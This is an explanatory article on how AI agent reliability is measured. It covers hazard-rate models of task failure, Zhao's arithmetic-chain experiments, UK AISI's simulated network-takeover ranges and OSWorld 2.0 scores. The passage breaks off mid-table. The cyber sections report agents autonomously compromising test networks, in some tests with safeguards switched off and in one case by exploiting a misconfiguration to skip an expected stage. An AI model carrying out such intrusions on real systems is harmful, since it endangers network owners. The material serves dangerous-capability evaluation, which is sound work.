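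Repeated runs also add less information when they all have the same result. Once an agent has failed a task six times, a seventh failure is little evidence of how it would do on other tasks of the same length, so METR would learn more from a new task than from another run at an old one. Nguyen and Fithian's method therefore gives less weight to additional runs of the same agent on the same task.

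Under the pⁿ model, agents fail through random slips, so an agent near its horizon should pass a task on some runs and fail it on others. The high share of sets in which every run had the same result suggests that many failures instead come from an obstacle the agent consistently cannot get past, though random slips may explain some of the mixed results.

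## Whether agents fail at a constant rate as a task goes on

The pⁿ model gives an agent the same chance of failing at every step. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025), a researcher at the University of Oxford, suggested that something similar holds for METR's tasks, with steps replaced by the minutes a person would need. Each agent would then have a roughly constant hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next minute of a task, given no failure so far. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so an agent's 50% time horizon would be its half-life.

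### What a half-life would mean

Let h be the half-life and t the human time for a task. Then

success probability = (1/2)^(t ÷ h)

Doubling t squares this probability. An agent that completes 70% of one-hour tasks would complete 49% of two-hour tasks and 24% of four-hour tasks. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do one day's work may fail at two. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

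Setting the probability to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

t = h × ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32 × h

The 80% horizon is about a third of the half-life, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.512, or about half. By the same formula, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the half-life and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, agents will reach a given task length at 99% reliability about four years after they reach it at 50%. With the 3.6-month doubling time that The Information reported in November 2026, the gap would be a little under two years.

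The pⁿ model predicts a constant hazard rate for a task made of many small steps. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that METR's tasks consist of steps that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first, because an agent that catches and retries a steady share of its errors would also have a constant hazard rate, just a lower one.

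The evidence in 2025 was informal. Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as the logistic curves, with one parameter instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which a constant hazard rate predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. The reported figure was 15, but both horizons come from the same logistic curve, so this isn't an independent test. People's success rates clearly fell more slowly than a constant hazard rate predicts. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate there was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting mistakes, or that the chart combined people of different abilities.

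*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a post by Jacob Hilton, offers a different explanation for why longer tasks are harder. A long task has more subtasks, so it is more likely to contain a very hard one, and that one may decide the result. In Hilton's model, the agent and the task each draw random numbers, and the agent succeeds if it draws the highest. The task's number of draws is proportional to its length. An agent with 60 draws beats a task with 30 draws 60 times out of 90. This produces METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1, and the slopes for 14 models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13. Hilton accepts that neither account is complete, since a constant hazard rate leaves out recovery from small errors and the random draws leave out failures on the easier subtasks. Ord replied that the constant hazard rate was a null hypothesis and that he expected something to beat it.

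### Hamilton's fits and Ord's change of mind

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's results with a Weibull curve, which statisticians use when a failure rate may change over time:

success probability = exp(−(t ÷ s)ᵏ)

Here s sets the time scale and k sets how the hazard rate changes. If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is Ord's. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, and if k is above 1, it rises.

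Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model. Most were around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. Ord was convinced because every model's k was below 1 by a statistically significant amount. A better fit alone would have been weaker evidence, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. In February 2026 Ord gave up the half-life hypothesis and concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". As models improved, k had changed little, and progress had come from lower hazard rates throughout the task.

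The choice of curve matters most far from the 50% horizon. These are the predictions for an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours:

| Curve | Success on 16-hour tasks | Success on 64-hour tasks | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate (k = 1) | 25% | 0.4% | 2.6 hours | 7 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 35% | 9% | 1.2 hours | 25 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 | 41% | 22% | 22 minutes | 0.3 seconds |
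| METR's logistic curve, slope 0.87 | 35% | 14% | 1.6 hours | 2.4 minutes |

With a lower k, the agent does better on very long tasks and worse on short ones. A 99% horizon of 0.3 seconds is not a reliable estimate, because it comes from extending the curve to task lengths thousands of times shorter than those that determine its shape.

Hamilton found that the logistic curve fitted METR's results slightly better than the Weibull. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, and notes that its 99% horizon is about a twentieth as long as the logistic's. More runs on the current tasks would not settle which curve is right, because METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with well under 1% of them faulty.

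### Easy and hard tasks in the same average

*Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (Proschan, 2000) describes a similar puzzle in the air-conditioning failures of a fleet of jets. The combined records seemed to show a falling failure rate, but each plane had a constant rate, which was higher for some planes than for others.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the same explanation could also account for METR's results. Suppose half the tasks at every length are easy, with a 10% chance of failure in each hour of human time, and half are hard, with a 50% chance.

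| Human time | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Apparent hazard rate in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 13% | 43% | 19% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 0.4% | 22% | 11% |

The last column is calculated from the averages. Going from 70% to 53%, for example, means losing 24% of the successes. The hazard rate seems to fall from 30% to 11% an hour, although it stays constant for each kind of task. This happens because hard tasks account for fewer of the successes as tasks get longer. By four hours, 91% of the successes are on easy tasks.

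A second agent whose tasks are all equally difficult and whose hazard rate actually falls from 30% to 11% would have the same average success at every length. A single pass/fail result at the end of each task can't distinguish the two agents. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper, and it applies equally to Hamilton's fits. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazard rates and mixed difficulties, fitting a Weibull curve gave a k of 0.53, lower than the typical value for real agents.

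Zhao also proved more generally that if the slope of METR's logistic curve is below 1, the hazard rate within each task could be falling, constant or rising. A suitable mixture of difficulties would produce exactly the same curve in each case. If the slope is above 1, then under Zhao's assumptions about how difficulty varies, the hazard rate must rise. Readers can check whether the slope is above or below 1 from METR's published figures, because a slope of 1 makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon.

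The limit is one-sided because averaging can only slow the fall in success. If hazard rates are constant, the average success rate on tasks twice as long must be at least the square of the rate on the shorter ones. One agent in Mittal (2026), *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, fell below this limit. The agents had to follow a hidden chain of links, inspecting each link in turn. Qwen2.5-72B reached the end of 87% of the chains with eight links, so constant hazard rates would imply at least 76% for sixteen links, but it managed only 13%. Judging from the rates, there were probably only 15 runs at each length, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large shortfall.

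Averages can also mislead within a single study. Mittal found a mean step accuracy of 0.61 across nine models and four kinds of task, and projected success rates of 42% for eight steps and 24% for a hundred. But if each step independently had a 61% chance of success, an agent would complete all eight only 2% of the time. The projections make more sense if Mittal calculated one for each combination of model and task and then averaged them, because the few combinations with nearly perfect step accuracy would account for almost all the successes at a hundred steps.

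### What repeated runs add

Running each task twice would distinguish the two agents in the example, which both complete 53% of two-hour tasks. The agent with mixed tasks would succeed on both runs with probability 0.81 × 0.81 on an easy task and 0.25 × 0.25 on a hard one, which averages 36%. The agent whose tasks are all alike would succeed on both runs with probability 0.53 × 0.53, or 28%.

The 36% is also the mixed agent's success rate on four-hour tasks. With a constant hazard rate, two runs at a two-hour task carry the same total risk as one run at a four-hour task of the same kind. Zhao's test uses this fact. It takes the rate at which two runs both succeed on tasks of length t, then finds the task length at which a single run succeeds equally often. If that length is 2t, the hazard rate is constant. A longer length indicates a falling hazard rate, and a shorter length indicates a rising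 one. For the agent with identical tasks, the two-run rate of 28% equals the single-run rate at nearly six hours, so the test correctly indicates that its hazard rate falls.

The test gave the opposite of Hamilton's result on METR's repeated runs, in which all attempts at a task often had the same outcome. The matching length for Claude Opus 4.5 in the Time Horizon 1.1 data was only about 1.3 times t. Nine of the ten models in that release with horizons of at least 100 minutes had 95% intervals that pointed to a rising hazard rate. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, who found that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. A constant hazard rate would make it four times shorter.

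This evidence is tentative. When Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on, none of the ten intervals excluded a constant hazard rate, and Zhao could not explain why. Runs launched together may also share problems, such as a server fault, which would make their results agree and falsely suggest a rising hazard rate. Zhao still found a rising hazard rate for three of the five models with enough data when using only pairs of runs from different batches.

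### The first steps of a longer task

Inferring the hazard rate within a task from tasks of different lengths also requires assuming that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps on their own. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption.

Suppose an agent completes 80% of 24-step tasks and 40% of 48-step tasks. It might get through the first half of the longer tasks 80% of the time, then fail in half of those runs. Or the longer tasks might be harder from the start, so that only 60% of runs get through the first half and a third of those fail later. The completion rate is 40% in both cases, but only the first satisfies the assumption, because the agent gets through the first 24 steps of a longer task as often as it completes a 24-step task.

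Zhao proved that if success rates fall as tasks get longer, some model that assumes the first steps are equally hard in short and long tasks will fit the final results perfectly, even if that assumption is false. Repeated runs do not remove this problem. Higher success rates on longer tasks would refute the assumption, but it is more likely to be wrong because early steps are harder in longer tasks, which final scores usually don't show. Without the assumption, a k above 1 in METR's data may only mean that difficulty for agents grows faster than the time humans take.

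### Zhao's four experiments

To test the assumption directly, Zhao used a 24-step arithmetic task that was identical to the first half of a 48-step one. Each prompt gave a starting number and two lists of numbers. At every step, the model multiplied its current number by the next entry in the first list, then added the next entry in the second. For example, starting from 2, entries of 3 and 1 give 7. A program could check every step.

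Each of the four experiments used 100 new problems, with eight runs at each length. The first three tested Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, and the fourth tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Zhao doubled the lengths for gpt-oss-20b because it got the first 24 steps right in every trial run at 48 steps. Zhao wrote down the main tests before seeing each experiment's results but didn't file them in an outside registry, so the evidence for that order is Zhao's own dated records.

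The drop in the table is the share of runs that got the shared steps right in the shorter task minus the share that did in the longer task.

| Experiment | Lengths compared | Drop on the shared steps | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Qwen3-8B, more random sampling | 24 and 48 steps | 15.5 points | 10.7–20.1 |
| 2. Qwen3-8B, more random sampling | 24 and 48 steps | 14.0 points | 9.8–18.4 |
| 2. Qwen3-8B, recommended sampling | 24 and 48 steps | 12.8 points | 8.3–17.6 |
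| 3. Qwen3-8B, recommended sampling | 24 and 48 steps | 9.5 points | 5.1–14.1 |
| 4. gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 steps | 31.5 points | 26.0–36.7 |

In the first experiment, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, and 573 of 800 did when it continued to step 48. The prefix assumption therefore failed for both models. In the fourth experiment, 69 of the 96-step runs gave no readable answer and were counted as failures. Even if all 69 had got the first 48 steps right, the drop in accuracy on those steps would still have been at least 22.8 percentage points.

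With the recommended sampling, Qwen3-8B's extra errors came late in the shared part. In the second experiment, the shorter and longer tasks showed almost no difference after six steps and only a 2-point difference after 18. On steps 19 to 24, though, 1.8% of the runs that were still correct failed when the task was about to end, compared with 13.4% when it had another 24 steps to go.

The third experiment changed one part of the prompt at a time to find the cause. Adding a sentence that told the model to stop at 24 values raised accuracy on the short task by 3.3 points. Doubling the lists to 48 entries, while still asking for only the first 24 values, then lowered accuracy by 11.5 points. Asking for all 48 values, which also meant removing the added sentence, lowered it by a further 1.3. Together these changes make up the 9.5-point drop. For gpt-oss-20b, longer lists accounted for 16.9 points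 of the 31.5-point drop, and asking for more values accounted for another 11.4.

The longer lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt, far fewer than in most studies of long contexts. One possible explanation is that the model sometimes used a nearby entry instead of the right one. In a pooled set of 1,066 first errors, 68% matched the result of using a number one or two places away. But 38% also matched a number five or six places away, so many of these matches must be coincidences. The model also wrote 1.42 times as much text with the longer lists, so the experiment can't separate the effect of finding the right entry from the effect of a longer chain of reasoning.

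Accuracy also falls when the steps don't depend on each other. When Zhao replaced the chain with independent sums, doubling their number still lowered accuracy on the first 24 by 3.6 points. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect when they put unrelated questions into one prompt. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts when asked separately. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 points when ten such questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, shared a prompt.

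Li and colleagues attribute the loss to models reasoning less about each question. By their median trend, a question in a prompt of ten gets about 29% of its usual reasoning, and the questions that need the most reasoning are affected most. This fits Zhao's separate sums, where the text per step fell slightly. It fits the chain less well, because Qwen3-8B wrote 195 tokens per step in the longer task, compared with 144 in the shorter one.

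Zhao's tasks involved no tools, and both models are small, so these results don't show that the assumption fails for METR's agents. It could fail for them if tasks that take people longer also start with more to read, such as a larger codebase, but nobody has measured this yet.

### Questions that need checkpoints

Final pass/fail results show how often an agent completes tasks of a given length, and repeated runs help show whether it fails the same tasks every time. Finding where in a run the failures occur requires a checkpoint.

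Comparing two checkpoints in the same run can show whether failures come faster later on. If they don't, a run's chance of still being correct at step 48 should be at least the square of its chance at step 24. In Zhao's first experiment, the share of runs correct at step 48 was about 50 percentage points below the average of those squares. So the hazard rate was higher in the second half of the task on at least some of the problems. This conclusion doesn't depend on the prefix assumption, and it agrees with the falling turn accuracy that Sinha and colleagues found on the running total.

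Mittal found that average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. That average includes steps after a run has already gone wrong, so the decline combines new mistakes with the consequences of old ones. To measure the hazard rate, the grader has to record the first error in each run and, at each step, count only the runs that were still correct before it.

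To test whether a longer task makes its early steps harder, a benchmark needs a checkpoint at the same point in tasks of two lengths. Zhao recommends that benchmarks that already repeat runs also record whether each run is still correct at one or more fixed points, and include tasks with comparable openings. Running the same task at both lengths gives the most precise comparison, but it isn't essential. Zhao randomly split the 100 problems from the second experiment into halves 200 times, using only one length for each half, and the difference was still statistically significant every time. In the third experiment, it was significant in 76% of the splits.

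The answer affects how people should assign long jobs to agents. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the 48-step chain as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value. The failure rate for each block of six steps fell to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as in an ordinary 24-step task. The drop could have come from the shorter lists or from removing the model's earlier reasoning, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. In practice, someone would also have to check the intermediate result before the agent restarted from it.

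## A simulated network attack: steps completed and full takeovers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) already does much of what Zhao recommends by recording both how far each run gets and whether it finishes. AISI tests whether AI agents can take over simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. The first range, The Last Ones, is a fixed chain of 32 steps that ends in full control of the network. Across models released over a year and a half, the average number of completed steps rose, but no run completed all 32. In April 2026, a new model took over the whole network in three of its ten runs.

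### How AISI counts steps

According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the simulated network has about 20 machines in four sections, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. The agent starts with access to the network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) defines the partial score as the share of the 32 steps that a run completes, so every step has the same weight. The agents learned only whether they had finished the whole task, so they could not use the step count to judge their progress.

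AISI limits each run by tokens, counting everything the model reads, writes and reasons through. Its earlier comparisons used 10 million tokens per run. Its later ones used 100 million, at a cost of about $85 per run with Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *More compute, more capability* notes that no model completed The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens. The completion rate at 10 million was therefore zero for every agent, a floor effect that more runs at that budget would not have removed.

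### The two records

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, so no run finished the attack.

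AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first takeovers. Anthropic later gave AISI a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers that version and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also gives figures for the leading American models.

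| Model | Token budget | Average steps, out of 32 | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 100 million | – | 6 of 10 |
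| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | – | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 100 million | 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 100 million | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading American models, as of July 2026 | 100 million | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

With equal budgets, Mythos Preview completed six more steps than Opus 4.6. Comparing Mythos Preview's 22 steps with Opus 4.6's 9.8 would exaggerate the difference, because Mythos Preview had ten times the budget in that comparison.

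Ten runs also give only a rough completion rate, so Opus 4.6 might have completed a takeover with a few more attempts. The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview, three takeovers versus six, could be due to chance.

### What 32 equal steps would predict

The pⁿ model gives a baseline for these results, if a run ends at the first step the agent cannot pass. Agents can retry a step until their tokens run out, so p here includes any recovery from errors. Each average in AISI's record then implies a value of p and a completion rate:

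| Average steps | Implied p | Predicted completion rate | Actual takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (GLM-5.2) | 92.2% | 8% | 0 of 10 |
| 16 (Opus 4.6) | 95.3% | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| 17 (Kimi K3) | 95.8% | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| 22 (Mythos Preview, first version) | 97.6% | 46% | 3 of 10 |
| 28.5 (leading American models) | 99.3% | 80% | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Under this model, Opus 4.6 was already good enough for an occasional takeover, and an improvement of just over two percentage points per step doubled the expected takeover rate. The change from no takeovers to three in ten can therefore be explained without a sudden new ability, and to that extent it is an artefact of the scoring.

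The results, however, fall short of the prediction in every row. If every step were equally hard, the first four models would have completed about ten takeovers in 40 runs, but they completed four. A gap this large would not often arise by chance. More likely, the later steps are harder than the earlier ones, so many runs get well into the chain and then stop.

The average for Mythos Preview also combines two different groups of runs. The three takeovers account for 96 of its roughly 220 completed steps, while the other seven runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than the 16 for Opus 4.6. About four-fifths of the improvement over Opus 4.6 came from the three takeovers, so the step count in this case is not really an independent measure of progress.

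### Long steps and stalled runs

The best run before Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. AISI estimated at the time that an expert would need about 14 hours for the whole attack and about 6 hours for those 22 steps. The completed steps would therefore take an expert about 16 minutes each on average, and the remaining ten about 48 minutes each. Weighting the partial score by expert time would lower it from 69% to 43%. AISI later raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours, which may have changed these proportions.

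The time-weighted score isn't obviously better. By that measure, agents in early 2026 would have appeared to have more than half the work left, but the first takeover came about two months later. How long a task takes people is a rough guide to how hard agents find it, as METR's results also show.

Some runs stop because they run out of tokens and others because they get stuck. McFadyen and colleagues looked for models whose average score had almost stopped rising by the end of the budget, using a cut-off equivalent to a gain of less than 0.3 percentage points between 50 million and 100 million tokens. The newer version of Mythos Preview met this cut-off. With five runs, one extra step in a single run would have added 0.6 points, so no run can have completed another step after 50 million tokens, and those still unfinished at that point were stuck. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also levelled off, but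 at a much lower score. The other three models were still improving, so a larger budget would probably have taken them further.

A record of completed steps shows where a run got stuck but may not show why. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached step 7 using slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. AISI could not tell from these records whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Starting GLM-5.2 fresh just before the difficult step, as Zhao did with the arithmetic chain, would help separate the two explanations.

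A single hard step can also make the partial score jump. If agents keep stalling at step 11 and the next ten steps are easy, the first agent to get past step 11 will complete those ten as well.

### Evidence of faster progress

AISI has better evidence on the pace of progress from a separate set of short, self-contained cybersecurity tasks, which it uses to estimate an 80% time horizon with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

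The scoring of The Last Ones cannot have caused that result, because the result comes from different tasks. A growing budget cannot have caused it either, because AISI kept the limit at 2.5 million tokens. The finding also doesn't depend on one unusual earlier model, since leaving out any single model moved the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Part of the change in early 2026 therefore seems to have been a real acceleration.

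Its size is much less certain. Only six of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. Mythos Preview passed all six every time and GPT-5.5 passed five every time, so the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit for either model. AISI leaves open whether the two models are an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

The token limit affects the trend as well as individual scores. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. A team that keeps its limit low to make results comparable over the years will tend to underestimate how fast the leading models are improving.

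The step counts on The Last Ones support the same conclusion, but more weakly. At 10 million tokens, the average rose by 8.1 steps in 18 months, or about 0.45 a month. Adding the full 59% gain from a larger budget would raise that to only about 0.7 a month. At 100 million tokens, the average rose by six steps in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, or about three a month. But three successful runs produced most of that increase, so with slightly less luck it would have looked ordinary.

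### The industrial range

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has seven steps. Agents did worse on it than on the 32-step range, even though a chain of seven would be far easier to finish if all steps were equally hard. The best models up to February 2026 averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third step.

The first version of Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower either. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the range. A completion rate of zero would not have shown where the model got stuck. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 runs, and by June 2026 it had become the first model to finish both ranges.

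The February average of 1.3 steps out of seven gave little reason to expect a full takeover within four months. That average implies a per-step success rate (p) of about 57% and a completion rate of 2%, while three takeovers in ten imply a p of about 84%. Because the attack had only seven steps, all of them large, the partial score was also near its minimum. Partial scores give early warning when current models can reach some of the checkpoints, as they could on The Last Ones.

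### Completion or early warning

People who test models for dangerous abilities disagree about which of these numbers should count. One argument for completion is that an attacker who wants control of a network gains it only at the end of the chain. Developers have written their safety thresholds in similar terms. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model can reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity by devising and carrying out new attacks on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. An agent that reliably completes half of such an attack does not meet that description.

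If the threshold is completing the attack, an agent can meet it with a low success rate. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from a single takeover in ten runs that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself. An attacker can try repeatedly, and with a 10% chance of success per run, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 65% of the time. The security company Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all the attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $85 a run and one success in ten, each success would cost $850.

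This reasoning applies less well to a defended network, where a failed attempt may alert the owner and cause the next one to fail. The Last Ones had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The case for partial scores is that a safety team needs to know about a dangerous ability before it arrives. No run completed The Last Ones until April 2026, but step counts showed that agents were getting much further, and by February one run had passed two-thirds of the steps. UK AISI and CAISI found a similar pattern on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. Kimi K3 did not reach the final and most serious milestone in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models reached it in an average of 20. But it scored 32% across all the milestones, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%.

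Early warning also depends on the token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. An evaluator who tested the model only with the smaller budget could wrongly conclude that it was far from a dangerous threshold.

An unfinished attack can still do harm, because an intruder who never gains full control may have copied files or passwords along the way. A person can also take over where the agent gets stuck. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that AI can already carry out much of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Booz Allen is a consultancy that does business in this field, which is a reason for some caution about its warnings, but its point about the division of labour is sound.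 For a skilled attacker, an agent that completes 31 steps and fails the last is almost as useful as one that completes all 32. AISI's completion rates apply only to agents working alone.

The choice between counting steps and counting takeovers affects decisions about release. Anthropic at first limited Mythos to about 50 companies, and The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that critics thought the gains over earlier models were too small to justify this. In the same runs, the rise from 16 steps to 22 supports the critics, while the rise from no takeovers to three supports Anthropic. Takeovers seem the better guide for a release decision because they show that the model can complete the whole attack without help. The step count would have been more useful in February, when there was still time to prepare.

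### A range with no planned route

The Last Ones has since become too easy for the leading models. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presented results from a range with stronger security and no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

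Success on this one task jumped from 0% to 100% between the two models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same models on many tasks and reports large gains, though smaller than this one. Average success on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks, rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On the hard tasks in another of Irregular's benchmarks, success rose from 17% to 39%. As with METR's tasks, success on a single range can go from 0% to 100% while the average over many tasks changes much less.

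Without a planned route, there is no obvious list of steps to count. AISI could still set checkpoints at results that any successful attack would need, but agents may find ways around those too. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network misconfiguration that let the models skip a stage AISI had expected them to go through. Such a run passes under binary scoring, but a grader that required the skipped stage would have deducted points for the shortcut.

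The test was easier than a real attack in other respects. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network was small, and nobody was there to respond to the intrusion.

Both Astra models completed the attack in every uninterrupted run, so they tied on both full takeovers and steps completed. But GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

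## OSWorld 2.0: half the work done, a fifth of the tasks finished

The Last Ones scores a planned chain of steps. Office work rarely has such a fixed order. Someone filing an expense claim, for example, can check the bank statement before or after finding the receipts. *OSWorld 2.0*, which XLANG Lab published in June 2026, contains 108 workflows of this looser kind. In the first results, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of them and had an average partial score of 54.8%.

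### From two minutes to 1.6 hours

XLANG Lab released the first OSWorld in April 2024. Its *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes a revised version released the following year. The tasks take a person about two minutes each, and agents either pass or fail them. By August 2026, the top score on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) was 90.2%.

The median task in OSWorld 2.0 takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as in the original OSWorld. Agents edit videos, fill in visa applications and rebuild machine parts from drawings, using desktop software and 31 imitation websites for services such as email and banking. In some tasks new messages arrive while the agent is working, and in others the agent has to ask a simulated user for missing information.

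Tasks have an average of 27.25 checkpoints, all graded on the computer's final state. Programs do most of the checking, and a language model judges the rest, which accounts for 11.53% of the total score.

Partial-progress scores can be lower than pass/fail scores. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) scores agents on more than 2,800 subgoals across over 300 tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this measure, compared with 83.4% on the pass/fail OSWorld. One possible reason is that an agent can reach the right result without completing every expected subgoal.

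### Inside the expense claim

In the 493-step run at the expense claim, which scored 0.76, the agent had to do a lot of work to fill in a few fields on a form. The agent spent about half the run gathering information and was still checking the bank's records at step 249. It then wrote a short program to assemble three evidence documents, filled in five expense lines and submitted the claim at step 492.

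The checkpoints test the submitted claim and its attachments, so reading the policy affects the score only through what the agent enters on the form. One misunderstanding can therefore make an agent fail several checkpoints, and an agent that does all the research but never submits the claim may get little credit.

### The first results

XLANG Lab ran each agent once per task, with a limit of 500 steps, though some agents could take several actions in one step. Because a completed run has a partial score of 100%, the two published scores determine the average partial score for unfinished runs. For Opus 4.8, that average is (54.8 − 20.6) ÷ (100 − 20.6), or 43%.

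| Agent | Completion rate | Partial score | Average score of unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.5% | 49.3% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.9% | 49.1% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |
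| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | 18% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | 19% |

Even the best agent averaged less than half marks on the runs it didn't finish, so most of these runs were more than one small mistake away from success. With batching, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score, but Opus 4.7 completed more tasks. XLANG Lab concludes that the Opus models' real advantage is turning progress into finished work. The evidence for that is suggestive at best, because with one run at each of 108 tasks, the 95% range around Opus 4.8's completion rate is roughly 14% to 29% and overlaps GPT-5.5's.

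Extra steps raised partial scores more than completion rates. Snorkel AI, the project's data partner, publishes an *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard with results for three step limits. Without batching, Opus 4.7 had these scores:

| Step limit | Completion rate | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 4.6% | 20.3% |
| 300 | 13.0% | 39.8% |
| 500 | 13.9% | 49.1% |

The last 200 steps added more than nine points to the partial score but only about one completed task. GPT-5.5 completed 13% of tasks at all three limits. It used only 95 steps per task on average, so a higher limit made little difference.

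### Completion on longer tasks

Two people estimated how long each task would take a skilled user, and XLANG Lab divided the tasks into five groups by estimated time. The completion rates below are for runs with the 500-step limit.

| Human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
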